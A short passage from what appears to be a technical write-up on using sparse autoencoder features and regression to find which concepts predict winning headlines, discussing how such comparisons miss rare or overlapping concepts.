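These comparisons are an easy way to decide what to improve, but they measure lost predictive power rather than missing concepts. They can't detect anything that the embedding model left out. They can also miss a concept that is rare or overlaps with others. For example, the mention of photographs or images had the largest separation score of the headline concepts but barely helped predict winning headlines. If the SAE had never found it, the regression results would have been almost the same.
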